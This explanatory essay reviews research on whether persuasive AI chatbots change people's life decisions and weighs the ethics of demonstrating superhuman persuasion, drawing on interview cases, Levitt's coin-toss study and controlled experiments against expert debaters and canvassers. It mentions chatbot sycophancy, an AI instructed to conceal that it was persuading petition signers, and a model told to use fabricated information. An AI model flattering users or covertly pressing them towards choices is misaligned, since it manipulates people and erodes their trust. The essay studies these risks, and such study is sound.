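# Can persuasive AI apps change people's life decisions, and is it ethical to demonstrate superhuman persuasion?

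## What the claim says and what would prove it

AI persuasion means an AI system, usually a chatbot, changing what people believe, feel or do by communicating with them. Research on it has mostly studied political opinions, using conversations that last a few minutes and measuring the outcome as a rating on a scale. But people also talk to chatbots about their marriages, jobs and illnesses. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of users regularly ask for personal advice. Whether such conversations change major decisions is an empirical question, but it is hard to separate from the ethical question of whether anyone may run the experiments that would settle it.

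### One break-up

Katie Moran, a 33-year-old from New Jersey, left her boyfriend of six months in April 2025 after a week of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reuters interviewed her for *The rise of the AI gut check* (2025), which appeared in Tuoi Tre News. She had also confided in friends and family, but she says it was ChatGPT that helped her see the relationship as the source of her anxiety.

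We can't say that ChatGPT caused the break-up, because nobody can observe what Moran would have done in spring 2025 without it. She told Reuters that she had been avoiding a conversation with herself, so she probably had doubts before she typed the first message. Without ChatGPT, she might have left in June instead of April, or she might still be with him. Her account is good evidence of how the week felt to her, but much weaker evidence of what she would have done without the app, since she can't observe that either.

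The other people in the report make the problem clearer. Mike Brown, of Kansas City, had heard from his friends, his priest and his marriage counsellor that he should end his 36-year marriage before a 30-minute talk with the chatbot Pi made him feel sure. Julie Neis had decided to leave San Francisco for France before she asked ChatGPT where to go, and it recommended Uzès, a town of 8,300 people. ChatGPT quite plausibly determined which town she chose, but there is little reason to think it determined her decision to move. So "the chatbot changed a life decision" can mean that it changed whether someone acted, which option they took, when they acted, or only how confident they felt. Anyone testing the claim has to pick one of these meanings.

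### Persuasion, manipulation, life decisions

Persuasion is communication that changes what a person (the "persuadee") believes, feels or does, without force. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes reinforcing what someone already thinks. The narrower definition fits the question about life decisions better, because a chatbot that agrees with a decision someone would have made anyway has not changed what that person does.

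The definition does not require that anyone meant to persuade. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop the usual requirement of intent for AI, citing Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google did not want to convince him of that. Moran's case looks similar, since nothing suggests that OpenAI built ChatGPT to end relationships.

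Manipulation influences a person by exploiting their weaknesses or hiding how it works, instead of giving reasons they can examine. It overlaps with persuasion, so a single sentence can be hard to classify. ChatGPT told Moran, "You deserve someone who reassures you — not someone whose silence makes you spiral." That could be a reason, which she could check against six months of experience, or it could be sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with users, in which case it worked because it was pleasant to hear.

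A life decision is a choice that involves sacrifice, is hard to reverse and shapes later life, such as ending a relationship, leaving a job or refusing treatment. The category has no sharp boundary. To identify important decisions for *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), the economist Steven Levitt had outsiders rate each decision from 1 to 5, and he set the cutoff in a gap between moving house (3.45) and going on a diet (3.0). He admits that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

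### From opinions to life decisions

AI studies measure things that might lead to a life decision, but almost never the decision itself. It helps to arrange these measures as a ladder.

| Rung | For someone unhappy at work | What a researcher typically records |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Thinks that people in this position should leave | Agreement on a scale, before and after the conversation |
| Stated intention | Says "I will resign by spring" | How likely the person says the act is |
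| Small act | Signs up for job alerts | A click, a signature or a small donation |
| Followed advice | Asks for fewer hours, as the chatbot suggested | The person's own report some weeks later |
| Life decision | Resigns | The act itself, months later, ideally confirmed by someone else |

Feelings are not a separate rung. A conversation can leave someone calmer or more attached to the chatbot without changing what they think about their job, and those feelings may or may not lead them to act later.

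A chatbot that changes opinions a lot may not change decisions at all, for several reasons. The plainest is that someone who moves a slider from 40 to 55 loses nothing, while someone who resigns loses a salary. Levitt's data show how often people fail to act on their intentions. He asked people how likely they were to make a change in their lives, then had them toss a coin over it. Among those who had said they were 100% certain to make the change, only about 80% had done so two months later if the coin came up in favor of it, and fewer than half if it came up against.

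The people whose behaviour changes may also not be the ones whose opinions change. Getting someone to do something they already lean towards is mobilisation, and it need not involve changing their mind. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between how far a version of the AI shifted attitudes and how far it shifted behaviour, even though the behaviour was as modest as signing a petition. Brown's divorce looks like mobilisation. A questionnaire about his opinion of the marriage, given before and after his half hour with Pi, might have recorded no change. So an AI's effect on opinions, whether small or large, doesn't show how much it affects decisions.

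Researchers often measure an opinion within minutes of the conversation, but a life decision usually has to survive weeks of second thoughts and other people's advice. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on older work by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, note that someone can appear persuaded and show no lasting change in behaviour. Most people have also thought far more about the person they live with than about a given policy question, so a stranger's arguments should probably sway them less about that person.

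The rung "followed advice" covers anything a person does because a chatbot suggested it, from taking an evening walk to filing for divorce, so it may not be as close to the top as it sounds.

### What a trial adds to a story

Moran's story lacks a comparison, and an experiment supplies one. Suppose 200 people are wondering whether to resign, and a researcher randomly splits them into two groups of 100. In the first group, each person talks for half an hour with a chatbot that argues for resigning. In the other, the control group, each person talks with the same chatbot about their hobbies. Three months later, 30 people in the first group have resigned, compared with 22 in the control group.

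The effect is 8 percentage points (pp), the difference between 30% and 22%. A press release could describe the same result as "36% more resignations", which is also correct but sounds much bigger. The figure of 30 on its own is more misleading, because without a control group the app's maker could point to thirty resignations, and perhaps thirty grateful users, although about 22 of them would have left anyway. The same problem arises in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where well over half of the participants who had only chatted about hobbies later reported following the chatbot's advice.

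Researchers call drawing lots random assignment. If people chose their own conversation, those already close to quitting would tend to choose the one about resigning, and the groups would differ before the conversations began. Even with random assignment, the groups can still differ by chance. With a hundred people per group, chance alone would produce a gap of 8 percentage points or more, in either direction, about one time in five. With a thousand per group and the same percentages, the plausible range for the true effect would be roughly 4 to 12 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

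Preregistration and follow-up are two further safeguards. The researcher might also have asked about job applications, sleep and mood, and be tempted to report only the ones that changed. Preregistration puts the hypotheses and analysis on record before the data come in, so readers can check for this. Follow-up means measuring again later. If 41 people in the first group and 40 in the control group have resigned after a year, the chatbot brought some resignations forward but changed hardly anybody's eventual choice.

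Even a perfect trial of this kind would not identify the eight people who resigned because of the chatbot. All thirty people who resigned could sincerely tell a reporter that the chatbot pushed them to do it, even though most of them would have resigned without it. A trial can show that conversations of a certain type change some decisions, but not whether one changed Moran's.

Levitt came close to running such a trial, but without a persuader. Starting in January 2013, his website invited people stuck on a decision to let a simulated coin toss settle it. They knew it was an experiment and consented. About 30% named a friend or relative who could confirm what they did, and Levitt surveyed everyone after two and six months. He collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job.

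If the coin had made no difference, half of the participants would have ended up doing what it indicated. On important decisions 56.1% did so at two months, which means that heads made a change roughly 12 pp more likely than tails. The effect on minor decisions was about three times as large, and on moving house he found none. Levitt thinks these figures are probably upper bounds, because the participants were unusual people, many never answered the surveys, and some who did may not have told the truth. He also showed each participant a randomly chosen fact relevant to the decision, and which fact they saw made no detectable difference. (Both of the facts he quotes for would-be job-quitters favour quitting, so this says little about whether facts matter at all.)

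This makes claims about AI persuasion harder to prove. A coin toss offers no arguments and uses no information about the person tossing the coin. If it can move undecided people by about 12 points, a chatbot that moved similar people by the same amount would only match the coin, and its eloquence might have contributed nothing. To isolate the effect of persuasion, a trial would need a second comparison group that got an arbitrary push.

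### Three meanings of "superhuman"

The public debate about superhuman persuasion goes back largely to one social media post. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post with a count of 3.7 million views. Within about a week the press was treating it as a warning, as in Lee's (2023) *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Researchers had raised the subject earlier, including Burtell and Woodside in March 2023, but it was Altman's phrase that caught on. He did not say which humans he had in mind, or what the AI would persuade them of.

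"Superhuman persuasion" could mean that an AI is more persuasive than an average person. That is a low bar, since the average person is not especially persuasive and has little reason to try hard in an experiment. It could also mean that an AI beats the best human experts, as chess programs beat world champions. A claim of this sort needs to specify its terms. For example, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters in typed conversations about UK policy questions, and measured the difference in points on a 0–100 agreement scale. Leaving out any of those details would make the claim much broader than the evidence supports.

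The claim could also mean that an AI can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published two months after Altman's post, used a similar definition. A model as persuasive as a conversation with "a typical randomly-assigned individual" was medium risk, and one as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" was high risk. The framework reserved the word "superhuman" for the critical level, where a model could persuade "almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their own interest. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the framework, as Fortune (2025) reported.

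Unlike the "almost anyone" meaning, the other two are comparisons, so an AI can meet them while persuading very few people. If the best human persuader wins over 8 listeners in a hundred and an AI wins over 12, the AI is superhuman by the expert standard, even though it failed to persuade 88. Beating debaters, even by a clear margin, therefore doesn't show that an AI can persuade almost anyone. People who disagree about whether superhuman persuasion has arrived are often using different meanings of the term.

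None of the three accounts for cost, which may matter more than any of them. OpenAI worried about even an average persuader because it would resemble a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. AI can also persuade people by accident. By October 2025, this worried Altman more than an intentional takeover, according to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

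### Why demonstration is an ethical problem

Researchers can study changes in opinion with little harm to anyone. Schoenegger and colleagues had persuaders argue for wrong answers in a quiz. Participants consented after learning what the study involved. Afterwards, the researchers told them what had been done and why, and gave them the correct answer to every question that had one. Someone persuaded of a false answer about the first person to swim the Channel could therefore correct it the same day.

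This stops working for the stronger claims. To prove convincingly that AI can change life decisions, researchers would need a chatbot that persuades people to leave a job or a partner when they would otherwise have stayed. Levitt remarks that economists cannot make people quit their jobs or leave their spouses, so he recruited people who were already torn and randomly advised half of them to stay put. A persuader that argues for one side lacks that neutrality. Testing the "almost anyone" standard would be worse still, because it requires persuading people to act against their own interest, so a successful demonstration would by definition harm them.

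Luettgau and colleagues did not deliberately vary how serious the problems or the advice were, which they say would have been "ethically very challenging". *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test that avoids harming people by having AI models try to persuade simulated users. But the test measures whether a model is willing to try, so it can't show whether a person would give in. The more a change matters to someone's life, the more that person stands to lose in an experiment that proves it can happen, and a debriefing does not restore a lost job or relationship.

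## Experiments on opinions, petitions and donations

Opinion ratings, petition signatures and small donations involve less commitment than life decisions. But the experiments that measure them have control groups, which newspaper interviews and chat records lack, and the newest ones compare AI with professional persuaders.

### Contests with ordinary people

Two experiments from 2025 compared chatbots with ordinary survey participants as persuaders. Schoenegger and colleagues ran theirs in February 2025 with 1,242 Americans. Either a human or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade quiz takers to choose an assigned answer. Quiz takers gave the AI's answer 67.5% of the time and the humans' answer 59.9% of the time. The assigned answer was right or wrong at random, so someone who ignored the persuader would still have given it about half the time. When the assigned answer was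 wrong, quiz takers gave it 45.7% of the time with the AI and 35.4% with humans, so they resisted both more than half the time. About 91% of the people who faced the AI recognised it as one, so disguise doesn't explain the gap. The AI's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each later question. Schoenegger and colleagues also cite an earlier debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which an AI with personal information about its opponent was 81.7% more likely than a human to increase agreement. That figure is relative, so it can't be compared with the percentage-point gaps above.

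Also in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes an AI persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Personalisation, or giving the AI facts about the user so it could tailor its arguments, added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. A 200-word message from the same models moved people by 6 to 7 points, and a conversation added about 3 more. The personalisation result may not apply to personal advice, because someone who has spent a week telling a chatbot about her boyfriend has given it far more information than these models had, which was a participant's age, party and stated reasons for an opinion.

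### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled persuaders, which neither of these studies did, and took care to give the humans a fair chance. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. They published the first version, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, in June 2026 and later revised it as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with some different figures and a follow-up survey.

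Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Each persuadee rated one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then randomly matched the persuadee with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human. They typed back and forth for a median of six turns and 14 minutes, then answered the same three questions again. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to lead with information.

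The least skilled human persuaders were a representative sample of British survey workers. To find more skilled ones, the researchers ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, so the topics suited them. They earned up to £15 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI. Finally, the researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

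| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Shift compared with control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | No preparation; £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 earlier conversations; £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice; £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
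| 56 elite debaters | About eight paid hours of research; £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The AI's own effect was 12.9 points. Someone who would have ended up at 45 after chatting about nothing in particular would, on average, have ended up at about 58 after talking to the AI. The debaters' effect was nearly two thirds as large. Skill made surprisingly little difference among the humans. The gap between world-class debaters and random survey workers was 3.6 points, smaller than the gap between the debaters and the AI. The canvassers did slightly worse than the amateurs who had won the tournament, perhaps because a career of talking to people face to face doesn't prepare anyone to persuade them in writing.

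Averages like these could hide a few exceptional persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for them in the first two experiments and found none. Of 318 estimates for individual persuaders, the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. Their method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which is sensible when someone has held only about twenty conversations but makes a real outlier harder to spot. Without this adjustment, three estimates were higher than the AI's by a statistically significant margin, but chance alone would have produced about sixteen if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

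The AI led the humans on all ten issues, but by much more among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. Its lead was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. The lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, versus 7.0 among those who knew less). This is relevant to life decisions because people know their own marriages and jobs far better than they know pension policy.

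### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

If the AI won by technique, people should be able to learn it. To test this, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written in their place. Chess players have plausibly learned a lot from studying their games this way.

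After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Eight hours of practice is little compared with the nine years these debaters had competed on average, so the result doesn't rule out people learning more from AI over a longer period.

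In the first experiment, a typical debater's reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore also limited some of the AI's replies to an average of about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a plausible range of 1.7 points either way. The unrestricted AI beat the limited AI by 4.2 points, almost exactly as much as it beat the coached debaters.

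This is the most informative result in the paper. The model, its training and its instructions to persuade with information stayed the same, but with less text it was about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater. The AI's advantage over these people therefore didn't come from a rhetorical skill that still works in 51 words.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's persuasive advantage comes from claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed.

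Several findings fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings most on questions about information. Persuadees' scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their scores for feeling understood or enjoying the conversation. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts raised its claims per conversation from under 10 to more than 25, and that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

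But this explanation isn't proven. Slowing the AI changed its speed, reply length and claim count all at once, and people who wait a minute and a half for each short reply may lose interest. Coaching also added only about 1.6 claims per conversation for the debaters, a 54% increase, so they must have ended up with fewer than five. The slowed AI made about 12 and only tied with them. If claims were all that mattered, the AI should have won. The coached debaters probably had some other advantage, and claim density may explain the difference between a fast AI and a slow one better than the difference between an AI and a person.

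The chat interface also made things harder for the human persuaders. To keep AI-generated text out of their conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Debaters who could paste in prepared paragraphs would have been able to deliver far more material. The 4.6-point lead was over experts who had to compose everything on the spot, so the experiment was a fair test of conversation but not of everything an organised campaign could do.

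Whether the AI's claims were true seems to have made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive it was. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. This is only an association, since nobody randomly assigned persuadees to hear true or false claims. The 2025 study came closer to testing the effect of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

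The more practical worry is that an AI becomes less accurate as it tries to say more. The share of accurate claims from that version of GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. A company that trained a chatbot purely to persuade might unintentionally make it less truthful. This isn't inevitable, since accuracy varied widely in the 2026 experiments, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

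These experiments did not test persuasion about relationships or medical treatments, so it is unclear how much of this applies to personal decisions. A chatbot can produce 37 claims about the state pension age because there are many facts about pensions that most people don't know. When a user is deciding whether to leave her husband, the most important facts are ones that only she knows. The chatbot can add statistics about divorce, but it has to get those facts from her. Medical decisions are different, because patients often lack the outside information that these models supply in bulk. So if claim density is the main mechanism, AI should be more persuasive about treatments than about relationships.

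### Asking for a pound

The fourth experiment of 2026 measured donations, because changing a rating costs participants nothing. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation with a median length of ten minutes, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

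People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than the control group (about 21p), and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more (about 7p). In the June version of the paper, the increases were 17.2 and 6.4 points. In both versions, the AI increased donations by roughly three times as much as the canvassers did.

This is stronger evidence than any rating, because the participants actually gave up the money. It is still an odd test of canvassers, who normally talk to people in person but here typed to anonymous survey participants about a pound the participants didn't have an hour earlier. In the June figures, the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, while the average gift among donors was about 13p higher. So a good part of the AI's advantage probably came from people who would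 have given something anyway and decided to give more.

The researchers also asked participants about seven ways a conversation might have led them to give, such as stirring their emotions, helping them plan or making them imagine regretting it if they didn't. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. Hackenburg and colleagues read this as a sign that the AI is good at many kinds of appeal. Participants who liked a conversation may also have rated it highly on everything, in which case the ratings are weak evidence of why anyone donated.

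### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees to answer the same questions again. They had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who respond to such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers found no difference between the groups in how much they donated.

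The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had a shorter follow-up and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and issues, so their results can't be combined into a single decay curve, but together they suggest that more than half of the effect disappears within weeks and most of the rest within a year.

This is fairly reassuring for opinions. Someone whose view of the pension age shifts by 13 points in January has mostly shifted back by November and probably did not act on it in between. But for an irreversible choice, the effect only has to last until the person acts. The donors who gave nothing extra in the follow-up did not get their first donation back, and a person who resigns the morning after a persuasive conversation is still unemployed when the effect wears off.

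Some decisions take much longer to carry out than others. Divorce involves lawyers, paperwork and months in which other people give their opinions, so a persuasive effect that halves in a few weeks may well be gone before the divorce is final. Ending a six-month relationship can take one text message. An app designed to exploit a short-lived effect would therefore work best on decisions that people can carry out immediately, and waiting periods should protect people from it.

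However, the experiments gave people a single conversation on an issue, or occasionally a second one in a later study. Katie Moran talked to ChatGPT for a week, and many users come back every day. Daily conversations might renew the effect before it fades, or people might get used to the chatbot and discount what it tells them. The shrinking lead in the quiz experiment is a hint of the latter. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future work. For life decisions, it is probably a bigger gap in the evidence than the exact rate of decay.

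### Petitions and people who already agree

In April 2026 several of the same researchers published a study of political action, with 14,779 participants in two experiments. An AI tried to persuade some participants to sign a real British petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. Afterwards everyone could sign the petition in a pop-up window by entering a name and email address, which went to the organisation behind the petition.

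Talking to the persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. These effects are large by the standards of political campaigning, but the comparison isn't quite fair because campaigners rarely get ten minutes with someone who is being paid to take part.

This study found no correlation between attitudes and behaviour when it compared versions of the AI, each a combination of a model and a set of instructions. If changing minds is what gets people to act, the versions that shifted attitudes most should also have collected the most signatures, but the researchers saw no sign of this. Supplying information, which had worked so well on attitudes, showed no particular advantage for signatures either. So neither a company nor a regulator could use an attitude survey to find out which of the company's chatbots is best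 at getting people to do things.

This result is limited because the versions produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The second experiment tested eight strategies, including emotional appeals, concrete plans for when and how to act, a series of small commitments, and evidence of what one signature achieves. All eight increased signing, and the best and worst were within 7.5 points of each other. The experiments seem to rule out a strong link between attitudes and action, but there may be a weak one that they couldn't detect.

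The better evidence that opinions and actions can change separately is that the AI shifted attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but produced signatures mostly among people who had. People who already gave the petition the top rating couldn't rate it any higher, but the researchers checked and concluded that this limit didn't account for the pattern.

This is mobilisation, which can look very different from persuasion measured by a survey. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people sign a petition only if their support is above 80 out of 100 and someone has given them a reason to do it now. A chatbot that moves an opponent from 20 to 40 greatly changes that person's attitude but gets no signature. The same chatbot might get a signature from a supporter at 90 without changing their rating. A survey would count only the first conversation as a success,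 even though the petition's organisers wanted the signature.

Mobilisation probably matters more than changing minds in life decisions, because people who ask chatbots for advice are often leaning one way already, as Mike Brown probably was before he consulted Pi. People who are content with their marriages don't usually ask about divorce. An AI could push many of those who do ask into acting, even if it couldn't persuade happily married people to leave.

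However, people fail to sign petitions they agree with for different reasons than they fail to leave partners they are unhappy with. A supporter who hasn't signed usually hasn't got round to it, and may never have heard of the petition. Ten minutes of conversation and a pop-up window remove that obstacle. Someone who has wanted a divorce for five years may be held back by children, money or fear, and a chatbot can't remove those obstacles by making it easier to act. So the 19.7 points can't be used to estimate how many unhappy spouses an AI would prompt to leave, even though the mechanism might be the same.

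The petition experiments don't show how much the AI's arguments contributed. Nobody asked the control group to sign anything until the window appeared, so the effect combines the request, the attention and the arguments. The eight strategies had similar effects, so almost any sustained request may have worked. Levitt's coin toss moved people on much larger decisions without any arguments. The petition experiments had no group that received only a plain request. The donation experiment has a somewhat better comparison, because professional canvassers also asked for money and got much less. At least in that setting, the AI added something beyond what a professional's request could achieve.

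### Paid strangers and low stakes

All these participants were paid. In the 2026 experiments they earned about £12 an hour, which kept them reading replies of almost 300 words on subjects they might never have chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be the most important limit on what AI can do in politics, because it is unclear how many people would have such a conversation voluntarily. This objection is much weaker for personal advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job has chosen the subject and may discuss it for hours without being paid. If anything, the experiments could understate how closely she attends to the AI's replies.

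The experiments could overstate AI's influence for another reason. Each participant heard one persuader argue for one side and answered within minutes, without a relative or anyone else arguing the opposite.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. In the revised paper, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text takes place between friends, or between doctors and patients, and that such relationships can make a message unusually effective. They caution that an AI that outperforms a stranger may not outperform someone the listener knows and trusts. A comparison with a trusted person would be the most useful one for life decisions, since few people consult a world champion debater about their marriage. The experiments also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who might do better than debaters at persuading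 people who aren't judging a debate.

Typing also favours the AI. It can fill a screen in a second, but in speech it would have to slow down to a pace people can follow, and reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. Slowing the AI down eliminated its lead in text, so its lead might be much smaller in conversation by voice. A person in the room can also notice a hesitation or put a hand on someone's shoulder. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening on a video call added nothing.

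The biggest difference between these experiments and life decisions is how much people give up by complying. The largest sum that anyone in these experiments could give away was a £4 bonus, in the first petition study, which the researchers had just given them. A sympathetic person has almost no reason to refuse a request of that size. People have much stronger reasons to refuse when they could lose a salary or a home, and a persuader who is excellent at overcoming weak resistance may or may not be able to overcome strong resistance. Hackenburg and colleagues name large donations, votes and compliance with public-health policy as higher-stakes outcomes on which AI might perform differently, though most of those would still be easier to live with than a resignation that turned out to be a mistake.

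## Experiments on health, career, relationship and money choices

Personal advice is harder to study than opinions about pensions because people bring different problems, the chatbot gives each of them different advice, and researchers usually have to rely on participants to report what happened next. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, with 2,302 people and a follow-up after two to three weeks, probably comes closest to testing life decisions. Other experiments are more controlled, but they use milder conflicts, pretend decisions or products that don't exist.

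### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the experiments with debaters. In July 2025 they recruited a broadly representative sample of UK adults and ran two sessions. In the first, participants filled in questionnaires about their mood, sleep, work and social life. They then chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. Some questions were close to life decisions, such as whether they had chosen the wrong career path or wanted the same things as their partner. Others were more mundane, such as whether they exercised too little.

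A computer then randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. In eight of them, the participant spent 20 minutes discussing their problem with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. These eight conditions were all the combinations of three settings:

| Setting | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A brief instruction to keep the user safe | A long list of rules, such as checking whether the advice could be risky for this user |
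| Actionability | Any kind of advice, in the manner of a good friend | Specific, repeatable steps, in the manner of a skilled counsellor |
| Personalisation | No background file | The user's demographics and questionnaire answers |

In the ninth condition, the control group, people talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

Immediately afterwards, participants repeated the mood and well-being questionnaires and rated how likely they were to follow the advice. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them reported whether they had followed it. Dropout was similar in every condition. If people whose advice had gone badly had been more likely to drop out, the chatbot would have looked better than it was.

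The trial had more safeguards than an ordinary chatbot. Participants gave written consent, knew they were talking to an AI, and were warned to treat its advice with caution. After each session they got information about mental health support. The researchers also built a filter that checked every reply before the participant saw it. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors helped write grading rules, and experts used these rules to grade about 6,700 examples of advice from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The team trained a small language model on these grades. Whenever this model classified a reply as harmful, GPT-4o wrote a new one.

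The researchers later read the blocked replies and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one such reply. The long list of safety rules made no detectable difference to how often such replies occurred.

These numbers are reassuring, but they include only the harmful replies that the filter caught. The filter classified 96% of test examples correctly, but the researchers had first removed the middle grade and the examples on which experts disagreed most. Agreement among the experts was low, at 0.35 for medical advice and 0.11 for mental health, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Professionals may not share a clear standard for what counts as harmful advice about people's lives, in which case no filter can learn one. Luettgau and colleagues caution that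 their results describe GPT-4o with this filter in one short conversation, so they don't show that AI advice is safe in general.

### Three quarters followed the advice, and so did most of the hobby group

Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had only talked about hobbies. The difference is about 16 percentage points, with a plausible range of 10 to 22. The paper's abstract gives the 75% without the 59.5%, which makes the chatbot look far more influential than the comparison with the control group does.

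GPT-4o also gave advice in the chats about hobbies, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, although nobody had instructed it to. Many of the reports of following this advice could be true, because someone who hears about a new board game can easily try it within three weeks.

Many of these reports could also be false or exaggerated, and nobody verified what participants did. Luettgau and colleagues mention the wish to please and faulty memory as possible problems. Participants may say they followed the advice out of politeness, and a person who went for a walk they would have taken anyway may remember it as following the chatbot's suggestion.

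The control figure may be high because people readily follow small suggestions from a chatbot, or because they readily say that they did. We can't tell from the trial how much each contributed, but either one makes the 75.6% less impressive.

Subtracting the control figure only partly solves the problem, because the two groups received different advice. In the imaginary trial about resigning, everyone could resign, so the difference in resignations measured the chatbot's effect. Here, people were asked whether they had followed the particular advice the chatbot gave them. Suppose GPT-4o tells 100 tired people to give up evening coffee, and 76 report that they did. To find out how many did so because of GPT-4o, we would need to know how many similar people gave it up without being told to. The hobby group can't provide this number, because nobody asked them about coffee.

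The 16 points are therefore the difference between how often people reported following two kinds of advice. The true effect on behaviour could be larger if the hobby group really tried new games and hardly anyone would have made the personal changes unprompted. It could be much smaller if people mostly reported things they were about to do anyway. The personal conversations also contained more advice, which gave participants more chances to follow at least some of it.

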